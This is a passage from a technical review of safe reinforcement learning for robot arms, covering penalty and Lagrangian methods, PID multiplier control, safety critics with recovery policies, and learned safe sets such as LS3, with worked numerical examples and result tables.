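Thananjeyan and colleagues accept that their method requires violations, but say that people can supervise them or write the controller that causes them. The robot then has fewer uncontrolled violations when it learns by trial and error. They add that the data could come from accidents during earlier tasks. On the surgical robot, they collected violations by guiding its tool towards the nearest of several 3D-printed obstacles. They started the tool on the left and right sides of the workspace equally often, to reduce errors in places with no data.

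This answer is convincing when a slow, controlled touch does little damage. It is weaker for a pane of glass, which may break at the first touch even with a person watching. Supervision also affects the data. A careful operator will keep the robot slow, so the recordings would lack the fast entries that are most dangerous and most likely to leave the robot too little room to brake.

The robot can enter a virtual zone without damaging anything. In a second experiment on the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues declared an empty area in the middle of the workspace off limits and supplied 10,000 transitions of data. For a real hazard, a team could remove the fragile object while collecting data, although the object would then be missing from the images. The team could also forbid a margin around the object and record the robot entering only the margin.

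Wilcox and colleagues collected their data differently on hardware. For the cable-routing task, they recorded 420 successful runs and 150 random ones, and they do not describe any runs in which a controller aimed for the obstacle. In the random runs, the robot followed a successful path for a while and then moved at random, so any collisions happened by chance. LS3 still violated the constraint less often than the two methods they compared it with. A cable brushing against an obstacle does little harm, but random movement would be a risky way to collect examples near anything fragile.

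## Methods that put a price on violations

Many learning methods penalise violations during training, because a network that recognises the forbidden region may still move the arm into it. The designer can fix the size of the penalty before training, or the method can adjust it as training proceeds.

### Why one penalty does not suit every task

With a fixed penalty, the designer subtracts p from the reward for every step in the forbidden zone. For example, a shortcut might reach the goal in 30 steps, 5 of them in the zone, while a safe detour takes 45. If each step otherwise earns −1 and the arm can continue after a violation, the shortcut scores −30 − 5p and the detour scores −45, so the detour is better only if p is more than 3.

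Suppose the designer now moves the goal so that the shortcut still takes 30 steps but crosses a corner of the zone for only 2 of them, and the detour takes 70. The penalty now has to be more than 40 / 2 = 20. A penalty of 5, which would have kept the arm out of the zone before the move, is now too low.

A very high penalty can hurt task performance, as it did on the LS3 arm, so setting one for every task is not a solution. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward, so a designer who doubles the reward has to double the penalty too.

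In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) measured how much the best weight can vary. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a target speed while using little electrical power. The table shows how far its average speed was from the target, in metres per second, with four fixed weights on power and with a method that adjusts the balance during training. Each figure averages four training runs.

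| Target speed | Weight 0.003 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Weight 0.0001 | Adjusted in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.16 | +0.42 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.27 | +0.05 |

With the heaviest weight, the robot stood still regardless of the target. A weight of 0.001 worked well at the two lower speeds, but 0.0003 was better at 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, the adjusted version was slightly less accurate than the best fixed weight, but it used 361 watts instead of 594.

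Designers of robot arms still use fixed weights. *Fast Trajectory Planner with a Reinforcement Learning-based Controller for Robotic Manipulators* (2025) puts a weight of 0.1 on collisions and 0.001 on the squared distance from the target pose, both found by trial and error.

### Letting training find the price

The alternative is to choose a limit and let training find the price that enforces it. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The constrained problem (the CMDP) is to maximise J(π) while keeping J_C(π) at or below d. The Lagrangian puts both parts into one expression:

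L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. If a policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the minimum of L over λ is J(π), reached at λ = 0. If the policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. The policy with the highest minimum L is therefore the best policy within the limit.

In practice, training alternates between the policy and the price. The policy update increases J − λJ_C, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), and the multiplier update moves in the opposite direction:

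λ ← max( 0, λ + K_I ( J_C − d ) )

Here K_I is a learning rate. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This method requires few changes to an existing algorithm. *SGPC* (2026) lists Lagrangian versions of three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3.

In the original layout, the shortcut takes 30 steps, 5 of them in the zone, and the detour takes 45. If the limit is 2 steps in the zone per episode, the penalty that makes the two paths equally good is 3 per step in the zone. The designer did not have to work out this penalty in advance, but the best policy under the limit still drives the arm through the zone in 40 per cent of episodes, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. Its average return is −39, compared with −45 for always taking the detour.

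At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method from 2017, looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and has a predicted cost within the limit. It carries no price over from one update to the next. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, credit it with nearly guaranteeing that every update meets the limit, but add that its search for an acceptable step is slow. Bohez and colleagues object that such methods assume the starting policy is within the limit, which may not be true of an untrained arm. In the 2019 Safety Gym comparison, CPO earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian but went much further over the limit.

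### Why the price overshoots

The plain update adds up past errors, so the multiplier responds late. In the example, an arm that always takes the shortcut exceeds the limit by 3 steps. With K_I = 0.1, each update raises the multiplier by 0.3, so it takes ten updates to reach 3. Until then, the arm drives through the zone in nearly every episode.

The price then rises too far, because a neural network needs many updates to learn the detour and the price keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit. The price peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the price slowly falls, and the cost rises above the limit again. Stooke and colleagues show a run with the four-legged robot Doggo in which cost and price cycled this way throughout training, with the price a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

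Building on work by Platt and Barr from 1988, they explain the cycles with an equation from mechanics. In a simplified version with a single policy parameter x, let g be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and G the slope of g with respect to x. If learning moves x steadily in the direction that improves the Lagrangian, and λ changes at the rate αg, then:

ẍ + Aẋ + αGg = 0

This equation describes the motion of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost back to the limit, and Aẋ acts as friction. A depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, which the designer usually can't choose. If A is small, the parameter swings back and forth past the limit.

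Suppose the price also includes a term βg, which depends on the current error instead of the sum of past errors. The friction then becomes A + βG², and since G² is never negative, the new term can only add friction. The derivation assumes smooth learning and a cost that must equal the limit exactly, so it explains why the cycles occur but does not predict their size in a real training run.

### The PID version step by step

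Stooke and colleagues replaced the plain update with the feedback rule of a PID controller. The error is now the cost minus the limit, and the output is the price. Each round of training has six steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost per episode, J_C.
2. Calculate the error, Δ = J_C − d.
3. Add Δ to a running total I, and set I to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Calculate how much the cost has risen since the previous measurement, D = max(0, J_C − J_C,previous).
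5. Set the price to λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).
6. Update the policy to increase (J − λJ_C) / (1 + λ).

The division in the last step stops a high penalty for violations from causing very large policy changes. The rule reduces to the plain update when K_P and K_D are zero.

The table works through three rounds with invented numbers: a limit of 25, K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.01 and no derivative term.

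| Round | Cost | Error | Running total | Proportional part | Integral part | Price | Price with the integral alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 15 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

In round 3, the two parts add up to −0.10, so the rule sets the price to zero. With the integral term alone, the price is the same at a cost of 20 as at a cost of 40, and it is highest in round 2, when the cost is already falling. With the proportional term added, the price is high from the start and falls to zero when the cost is under the limit. The table uses the same costs for both versions, but in real training the higher price would also bring the cost down sooner.

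The integral term is still necessary. With only the proportional term, the price would be zero whenever the cost was exactly at the limit. If keeping the policy at the limit requires a price of 3, the cost would have to settle above the limit to produce that price.

The derivative term can raise the price before the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the cost rises from 10 to 20 while the limit stays at 25, the running total is zero and K_D is 0.05. The proportional part is −0.25 and the derivative part is 0.50, so the price is already 0.25. The derivative term ignores falls in cost, so it never lowers the price.

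### Results on Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested their method on four Safety Gym tasks. The limits were 25 for the point robot, 50 for the car, and 50 and 200 for the two Doggo tasks. They tried a wide range of K_I values with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four training runs for each setting.

On the Doggo task with a limit of 50, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1. A designer could therefore misjudge K_I by a factor of several hundred and still get a usable result. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training when K_I was below 0.1.

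Raising K_I is a poor substitute for the proportional term. On the other Doggo task, the integral term alone with K_I = 0.1 also stopped the oscillation, but the penalty weight jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward over 40 million steps. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty weight stayed fairly steady.

Stooke and colleagues also dealt with the problem of reward units by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. On the point robot, learning was then nearly identical whether they divided the rewards by 10, left them unchanged or multiplied them by 10.

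These results appear as curves, without a table of final scores, so the overall improvement is hard to quantify. Some of the limits are also loose. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit of 200 allows Doggo to be unsafe for 20 per cent of a 1,000-step episode. Ray and colleagues used a stricter limit of 25 when PPO-Lagrangian left Doggo with a return of about zero, so the later success at 50 and 200 does not prove that better control of the penalty would have fixed that failure.

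*LOCU* (2026) found the gains harder to choose when a policy has several limits. In its tests of a PID-controlled version of PPO, only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near those limits. Robot arms often need several limits. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025), for example, trains an arm with separate costs for collisions, moving its tip faster than 0.5 metres per second and turning a joint at more than 80 per cent of its maximum speed.

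A tight limit can also make the running total grow very quickly if the first policies are unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average of past errors. After ten rounds with an error of 15 each, the total would be 150, but an average that gives each new error a weight of 0.1 would be only about 10. However, this average fades to zero if the cost stays at the limit, and the price fades with it. The cost therefore tends to settle slightly above the limit, as it does without a running total.

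*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that change the amount of violation and adjusts the penalty to compensate. It treats the plain and PID updates as special cases, but the method has been tested only in simulation.

### Ordinary and constrained PPO on a Panda arm

Because Safety Gym has no robot arm, Kovač and Farkaš (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm*, connected its learning algorithms to a simulated Panda arm with seven joints. The arm had to reach a cube on a table without hitting an obstacle in front of it, and a collision had a cost of 1. The researchers compared ordinary PPO with the Lagrangian version, using two kinds of action: moving the tip in three dimensions or changing the seven joint angles directly.

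| Action | Average cost, ordinary PPO | Average cost, constrained PPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tip | 17.6 ± 1.3 | 11.9 ± 3.6 | 32% |
| Change joint angles | 23.8 ± 5.0 | 17.0 ± 1.9 | 29% |

Constrained PPO learned more slowly than ordinary PPO but eventually reached the same reward. The choice of action affected the cost about as much as the constraint did, since ordinary PPO moving the tip had almost the same cost as constrained PPO controlling the joints. Learning was also about twice as fast with tip movements.

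Kovač and Farkaš call these experiments a pilot. Training lasted at most 200,000 steps. They do not report the cost limit, so readers can't check whether the constrained policy met it. An average cost of 11.9 means the arm was still hitting the obstacle. The baseline was PPO with no collision penalty, so the comparison does not test whether an adjustable penalty works better than a well-chosen fixed one.

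### What a limit on average cost allows

The main objection to all these methods is that they control only an average. The arm that takes the shortcut in 40 per cent of episodes meets its limit exactly, and a perfectly tuned multiplier would not change that. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a success rate of 99 per cent may not be enough.

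A designer can make these methods stricter by lowering the limit, but if a single touch does all the damage, the limit has to be zero. The multiplier can then never fall, because the cost can't go below the limit, so every accidental violation permanently raises the penalty.

Another approach gives each state its own price, λ(s), which a neural network learns alongside the policy. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for self-driving cars, describes the ideal price as zero in a safe state, finite on the boundary, and infinite in a state from which the constraint cannot be met. These last states include doomed states, where no price can help. In practice, the program treats any price above a chosen threshold as infinite.

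Bohez and colleagues trained a walking robot to move at a minimum speed of 0.5 metres per second, and compared a single penalty multiplier with one that varied by state. The robot alternated between walking too slowly and too fast during training when the multiplier was the same for all states. It followed the target speed more closely and used slightly less power when the multiplier varied.

A network that sets a separate penalty for each state can oscillate more than a single penalty, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One reason is that networks generalise between similar states, so a high penalty in the forbidden region can spread to safe states beside it. This could keep the LS3 arm from taking a path close to the region. In theory, *EigenSafe* (2025) needed a penalty that depended on the state and action, but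 its experiments didn't require the extra network because a single penalty grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint.

Sootla and colleagues remove the multiplier. They give each episode a safety budget, subtract the cost at every step, and give the policy the remaining budget as an input. Once the budget is negative, every remaining step carries a large penalty n. With a budget of 2, the arm in the example exceeds its budget on its third step in the zone. If that is step 23 of 100 and n is 10, taking the shortcut saves 15 steps but loses about 770 points. The policy also no longer benefits from taking the shortcut in some episodes and the detour in others, because each episode has its own budget.

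The guarantee is exact only if the penalty n is infinite, so a real program uses a large fixed penalty instead. This is easier to choose than an ordinary penalty because it only has to be large enough, but a very large one could still discourage early attempts at the task.

### A visibility limit on a real Sawyer arm

Bohez and colleagues tested state-dependent penalties on a real seven-joint Sawyer arm. The arm held a 5 cm cube covered in markers and had to move it to random targets within a 20 cm workspace. Several obstacles stood between the arm and a camera, and at least one marker had to be visible to the camera 95 per cent of the time. The forbidden region is the set of states in which the cube is hidden from the camera, so it depends on the angle of the wrist as well as the position of the tip.

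The policy set the speed of the tip and the rotation of the wrist 20 times per second. It received joint readings and a signal showing whether the cube was visible, but no images, so it had to learn by trial and error where the obstacles blocked the view.

Training concentrated on visibility until visibility reached its 95 per cent target, after about 200 steps. Reaching then improved and levelled off after about 2,500 steps. By that point, the emphasis in training had shifted from visibility alone to about 80 per cent reaching and 20 per cent visibility, without anyone changing the weights by hand. The arm learned to follow the outline of an obstacle and turn its wrist to keep the cube in view.

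This is good evidence that an adjustable penalty can work on real hardware, but only weak evidence about preventing harm. Losing sight of a cube does no damage, and the 95 per cent target allows the cube to be hidden for 30 steps of a 600-step episode, or 1.5 seconds. Even when each state has its own penalty, the constraint applies to expected visibility from that state onwards, so it allows short lapses. Bohez and colleagues kept the obstacles in the same place during training and did not compare their method with a fixed penalty on this arm.

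### Limiting total and worst cost together

On ReDMan, the benchmark for robot hands, *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits the total cost of an episode to 35 and the cost of any single step to 1. ReDMan's original cost is mostly 0 or 1, so the per-step limit would have no effect. The paper therefore replaces that cost with one that grows with the severity of the violation.

The limit on single steps is awkward for standard algorithms, which work with sums. MDPO turns the worst cost into a sum by keeping a record M of the highest cost so far and counting only increases:

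increase = max( 0, c − M )

If the costs in an episode are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.3. They add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the episode. The policy also receives M as an input.

Each round of MDPO training first improves the policy for reward alone, using PPO. A correction then lowers the total cost and the worst cost while keeping the policy close to the improved one. Zhou and colleagues present this as an alternative to multipliers, but the correction still penalizes violations through two weights that rise when a cost is above its target and fall when it is below. The weights also respond to a rapid rise in cost, much like the derivative term in the PID rule.

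The experiments compared MDPO with three other constrained methods, including a Lagrangian one, on five tasks with three training runs each. All the methods had to respect both limits. MDPO generally kept the total cost below or close to 35 and had few violations at single steps. Its advantage in task performance was largest on grasping, while on the simpler tasks some other methods eventually did about as well.

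Zhou and colleagues also tested MDPO on two tasks with one correction at a time. With only the correction for total cost, the policy controlled the total but had more violations at single steps, since a brief violation adds little to a total of 35. This supports the objection to average limits. With only the correction for single steps, the policy had fewer of these violations but learned more slowly and less stably.

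The limit on single steps still does not guarantee that every episode stays within it. The formula applies the limit to the expected worst cost, so a policy with a worst cost of 5 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others could pass, because its average is 0.5. The program is stricter because it uses the 95th percentile of recent episodes, but it can still miss a violation that occurs in one episode out of fifty. Zhou and colleagues do not give the formula for their graded cost, so it is unclear how severe a violation with a cost of 1 is. They report the comparisons only as curves. They also ran the grasping policy on a real Tianji arm with a WujiHand, and it picked up the object, but they do not report how many attempts, successes or violations there were.

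## Safety critics, recovery policies and learned safe sets

A penalty changes what a policy learns from its violations, but it cannot stop the policy from taking a dangerous action during an episode. Recovery RL (2020) and LS3 (2021) both add a check before the robot acts. Recovery RL estimates the risk of each proposed action, and a second policy takes over if the risk is too high. LS3 predicts the outcomes of many short plans and avoids those that are likely to enter the forbidden region or end somewhere unfamiliar.

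### Estimating the risk of an action

Recovery RL's estimate comes from a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. Let Q(s, a) be that probability if the robot takes action a in state s. With C for the constraint indicator and γ for a discount between 0 and 1, Thananjeyan and colleagues define it recursively:

Q(s_t, a_t) = C(s_t) + (1 − C(s_t)) γ E[ Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ]

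If the arm is already in the forbidden region, C is 1 and so is Q. Otherwise, Q is γ times the expected risk at the next step. The factor 1 − C ends the calculation at the first violation, which keeps Q between 0 and 1.

In an invented example with γ = 0.8, an action has a 50 per cent chance of putting the tip in the zone at the next step and is otherwise harmless. Its Q is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An action one step earlier that is certain to lead to this situation has a Q of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

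To train the critic, a program takes a recorded step and calculates the right-hand side of the equation with a slightly older copy of the network. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. These updates spread information about a violation from the forbidden state to the step before it, and then to earlier steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate, so that errors tend towards caution.

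### Switching between two policies

Recovery RL has a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores violations, and a recovery policy, which chooses actions with a low Q. At each step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. With ε for the highest acceptable risk, the rule is:

- If Q(s, proposed action) ≤ ε, the robot takes the proposed action.
- If Q(s, proposed action) > ε, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead.

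Thananjeyan and colleagues separate exploring the task from avoiding violations because training a single policy to do both can settle on a poor compromise. The critic scores the action as well as the state, so the switch can reject a bad action before the robot reaches an unsafe state.

The critic learns from episodes in which both the task policy and the recovery policy took part, so a high score means that a violation is likely even if the recovery policy takes over later. In principle, this lets the task policy continue until the last moment at which the recovery policy can still prevent a violation. But if the critic reacts even slightly too late, the recovery policy takes over when a violation is already unavoidable.

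The recovery policy has two versions. In the model-free version, a network learns to output the action with the lowest Q. The model-based version learns to predict the robot's motion and searches for a sequence of actions with a low total Q.

### Why Recovery RL relabels actions

Suppose the task policy proposes a torque that would turn a joint right, towards the forbidden zone, and the recovery policy turns the joint left instead. If the task policy is trained on the leftward torque and its result, it doesn't learn what happens when it proposes the rightward torque. It may therefore keep proposing that torque, and the arm can get stuck near the edge of the zone.

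Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the step, storing the proposed action with the actual outcome. The task policy then learns that a rightward torque at this point moves the arm left, and that some other proposal might earn more reward. In effect, it learns in a modified environment where dangerous actions have safe results. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot actually took, because they have to predict its physical consequences.

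Relabelling proved essential in the task of lifting a block without toppling others. Without it, Recovery RL rarely completed the task.

The modified environment also changes during training. As the critic and the recovery policy improve, the same proposal in the same state can start to produce a different result. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally that the task policy will improve, but they assume that the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed after their initial training, when in fact both keep changing.

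### What Recovery RL achieved in 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the six simulated tasks for which they had recorded violations. They ran each method ten times and compared Recovery RL with unconstrained learning and five safety methods, including fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers. Four of the five safety methods used the same type of critic as Recovery RL, trained on the same recordings of violations. The experiment therefore tests fairly directly whether a critic works better for switching between policies or for training a single policy.

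Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations, and Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the first block-lifting task, the model-based version had the most successes and the fewest violations, while the model-free version did much worse. They suspect that planning ahead compensates better for errors in the critic.

Recovery RL was weakest when a second arm moved in and out of the workspace. On this task, it completed the lift less often than the best competing method, though with fewer violations. The recovery policy was in control during 55 per cent of violations in the model-free version and only 27 per cent in the model-based version, so the critic failed to detect the danger in many cases. These percentages also include late warnings, because the recovery policy counts as in control even if it took over one step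 before an unavoidable collision.

On the real surgical robot, the tool had to come within 2 mm of a target without touching the obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, but it was compared only with unconstrained learning and a Lagrangian method, with three training runs per method. It also had more successes and fewer violations than both when the forbidden region was an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace.

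The tuning may have favoured Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the discount and threshold that worked best for it and gave the same values to the other methods that used a critic. But they tuned the other methods' penalties separately for each task. The best fixed penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000, which is more evidence that no single penalty suits every task. On the first block-lifting task, Recovery RL was less sensitive to its threshold than the other methods were to their penalties.

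### Recovery interventions and on-policy learning

Recovery RL trains its task policy off-policy, so it can learn from actions chosen by another controller. PPO is on-policy, so the actions in its data should come from the policy it is updating. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a recovery controller takes over during PPO training. Treating the recovery controller's actions as the main policy's own biases the updates.

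Their solution starts from the probability of an entire episode, which is a product of the probabilities of each action and each resulting state. The main policy determines the action probabilities inside a designated safe region, and the recovery controller determines them outside it. Changing the main policy's parameters θ affects only the first group, so the slope of the expected return is:

∇J(θ) = E[ R × ( sum over steps in the safe region of ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

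R is the return of the whole episode. If the recovery controller acts for 20 of 100 steps, the update uses only the other 80 actions to adjust the main policy, but R includes the rewards from all 100 steps. The formula is exact for the return of the two controllers acting together, which can differ from the return of the main policy acting alone.

A common alternative, importance sampling, weights each action by the main policy's likelihood of choosing it divided by the recovery controller's. This does not work when the recovery controller always chooses the same action in a given state, because that action has no probability density to divide by.

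Daneshmand and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking and running robots, where a violation is a fall. The recovery controller takes over when the body's height or tilt is too far from a normal upright posture, so the method doesn't use a safety critic. The table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs. The last column also includes falls during the recovery controller's own training.

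| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant, with four legs | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer measure for a team that has to train a recovery controller from scratch. A team that already has a controller, or can reuse one for several tasks, gets closer to the larger reductions.

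These results depend on more than the bias correction. SafeExplorer also calculates the value of recovery periods directly and trains the main policy to imitate recovery actions, but only those from successful interventions. On HalfCheetah, the variant with only the bias correction earned the lowest reward in the comparison. On Ant, variants without the selective imitation reached the success threshold in at most two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten.

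Daneshmand and colleagues also added Recovery RL's relabelling to PPO, and this version did badly, with about 52,000 falls on Ant. It had no safety critic and no off-policy learning, so the result is weak evidence about Recovery RL as published. They attribute the poor performance to bias, but there is reason to doubt this. The switch in their tests depends only on the state, so the main policy's rejected proposal has no effect on what happens next. The proposal's contribution to the update should average out to zero, so it would add noise more than bias.

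Results depend heavily on the quality of the recovery controller. On another simulated robot, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. None of the tests used an arm. An arm with a stay-out zone would need its own recovery controller, perhaps one that brakes, and a rule that activates it early enough to keep the arm out of the zone.

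### How much warning a safety critic gives

Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with Recovery RL combined with SACfD, which starts from demonstrations. For the arm, they set the discount to 0.55 and the threshold to 0.7. Neither paper calculates how much warning such settings give, but it follows from the critic's equation.

If a violation is certain to occur n steps from now, the chain of discounts gives Q = γⁿ. With a discount of 0.55, an exact critic gives these values:

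| Steps until the violation | Q |
|---|---|
| 0 (already in the zone) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.003 |

Only the first value is above 0.7, so the recovery policy would not take over until the tip had entered the zone, and by then the simulator would already have frozen the arm.

The printed equation assigns the cost to the current state. A program could instead assign it to the next state. LS3's pseudocode records a cost after each action but does not specify which state the cost belongs to. If it belongs to the next state, every value moves up by one row. An action that leads straight into the zone then has a Q of 1, and the recovery policy gets one step of warning.

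The next table, calculated the same way, shows the greatest number of steps of warning for some of the settings in the two papers.

| Task | Discount | Threshold | Warning, cost on current state | Warning, cost on next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 comparison: arm | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| LS3 comparison: cable routing | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| LS3 comparison: block pushing | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
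| LS3 comparison: navigation | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Recovery RL: maze, from positions | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| Recovery RL: surgical robot, from images | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 | 6 |
| Recovery RL: lifting a block, model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 | 7 |

The surgical robot had the same discount as the arm but a threshold 14 times lower, which gave it five more steps of warning.

One step of warning can be enough if the robot can stop within a step, as it can when its actions specify a displacement. It is unlikely to be enough for an arm controlled by torques. The earlier example arm, moving at 0.4 metres per second, needs ten steps to stop. Ten steps of warning would require a discount of about 0.97 with a threshold of 0.7, or a threshold of about 0.0025 with a discount of 0.55. With a threshold that low, a tiny error in the critic would trigger the switch.

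Raising the discount has a drawback too. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic's risk estimates for their navigation tasks and found that a very high discount spread high estimates so widely that safe states were hard to distinguish from unsafe ones.

A learned critic may overestimate the risk and trigger the switch to the recovery policy earlier than the calculation suggests, especially since Recovery RL uses the higher of two estimates. Wilcox and colleagues do not report how often the recovery policy took over. They tried three or four pairs of settings for each simulated task and reported the best-performing one. If frequent interventions interfered with the task, this procedure would have favoured settings that led to few interventions.

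### The networks in LS3

LS3 does not use a safety critic. It makes its predictions in the latent space, and several networks share the work:

| Network | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The latent vector for a stack of images | The initial recordings |
| Dynamics model | The next latent vector, given an action | All recordings |
| Constraint classifier | The probability that a state is forbidden | Forbidden and allowed states |
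| Goal classifier | Whether the arm is in the goal | Final states of successful episodes, and other states |
| Value function | Discounted future reward | Demonstrations and new episodes |
| Safe-set classifier | Whether the arm has completed the task from this state before | States from successful and unsuccessful episodes |

The encoder is part of a variational autoencoder, whose decoder reconstructs the images. For each stack of images, the encoder outputs a distribution over latent vectors and draws one at random. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a term, weighted by one millionth, that penalizes this distribution for differing from a standard normal distribution.

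In the pseudocode by Wilcox and colleagues, the encoder trains only once, on the initial recordings. If the arm later reaches a pose or speed that isn't in those recordings, the other networks can learn from the new episodes, but the encoder can't learn to represent that pose or speed better.

The dynamics model consists of several networks that each predict a range of possible next vectors. The planner simulates each plan 20 times, using a randomly chosen network at each step. Where the data are sparse, the networks' predictions tend to differ, so the 20 simulations spread out.

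The planner needs the value function because the reward is −1 everywhere outside the goal. Over three steps, most plans have the same total reward of −3, whether they move towards the goal or away from it. The value function estimates the reward that will follow the last state of each plan, which lets the planner choose one that makes progress.

### Learning which states are safe

In LS3, the safe set contains the states from which the agent has already completed the task. It starts with the states in the 50 successful demonstrations, and every later success adds more. The reasoning is that if the arm reached the goal from a state once without entering the zone, it can do so again.

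LS3's definition of a safe state is narrower than the one in control theory, where a state is safe if some sequence of actions can avoid a violation from then on. An arm stopped in a far corner of the workspace is safe by the control theory definition, but it is outside LS3's safe set if no successful episode went there. The narrower definition also helps the arm complete its task, because it keeps the arm in places from which it has reached the goal before.

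Earlier methods stored the successful states and tested whether a new state was close enough to them. This test becomes slow as the collection grows and works poorly for images. Wilcox and colleagues replaced the collection with a classifier f, which outputs a score between 0 and 1 for a latent vector.

A simple way to train f would be to label every state in a successful episode 1 and every other state 0. But a good state can also occur in a failed episode, if the arm makes its mistake later. The starting position, for example, occurs in every episode. LS3 therefore trains the classifier towards a recursive target:

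target for s_t = max( 1 if s_t is in a successful episode and 0 otherwise, γ_S × f(s_{t+1}) )

On the arm task, γ_S is 0.3. If a state in a failed episode leads directly to a state with a score of 1, its target is 0.3 instead of 0. If its score has settled at 0.3, the target for the state before it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Suppose the arm succeeds in 60 per cent of episodes. With simple labels, the score for the starting position settles at 0.6. With the recursive target, and assuming that the next state has the same mix of outcomes, the score f settles at about 0.68, the solution to f = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3f. If γ_S were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the setting for block pushing and cable routing, the score would be about 0.94.

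This calculation suggests a modest effect on the arm, but Wilcox and colleagues found that with simple labels, LS3 learned the arm task substantially more slowly and performed significantly worse on block pushing. The recursive target does not remove the problem entirely. The safe set of Quessy and colleagues' point robot shrank after failures until the robot hardly moved.

### Choosing an action with the cross-entropy method

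LS3 chooses each action by searching through possible plans. Its search procedure, the cross-entropy method, starts with random plans and concentrates on the better ones. On the arm task, it works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 plans, each consisting of three actions.
2. Simulate each plan 20 times with the dynamics model.
3. Score each plan with the goal classifier and the value function, and subtract a large amount if the plan breaks a constraint.
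4. Keep the best 100 plans and fit a normal distribution to their actions.
5. Draw new plans from that distribution and repeat, for five rounds in total.

The arm carries out only the first action of the final plan. The planner then encodes the new images and plans again. Each action therefore takes 1,000 × 20 × 3 × 5 = 300,000 predicted steps, or more if the planner has to restart.

The estimated probability that a predicted state is forbidden must be at most 0.2, and the last state of the plan must be in the learned safe set. Wilcox and colleagues' text applies the first constraint to every state in the plan, but their formula applies it only to the current state and the first two predicted states. In the formula, the third predicted state only has to meet the second constraint.

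The second constraint can catch states in which a collision is already unavoidable but a three-step prediction misses it. If the arm is moving too fast to stop, its stacked images should not resemble those from successful episodes, so the safe-set classifier can reject the plan without predicting the collision itself.

To meet the safe-set requirement in the arm's settings, a plan's last state must initially score at least 0.5. If no plan qualifies, the planner multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and tries again, lowering it to 0.4, then 0.32, and so on until one does. This prevents the arm from getting stuck, but it also makes the requirement weakest in unfamiliar states.

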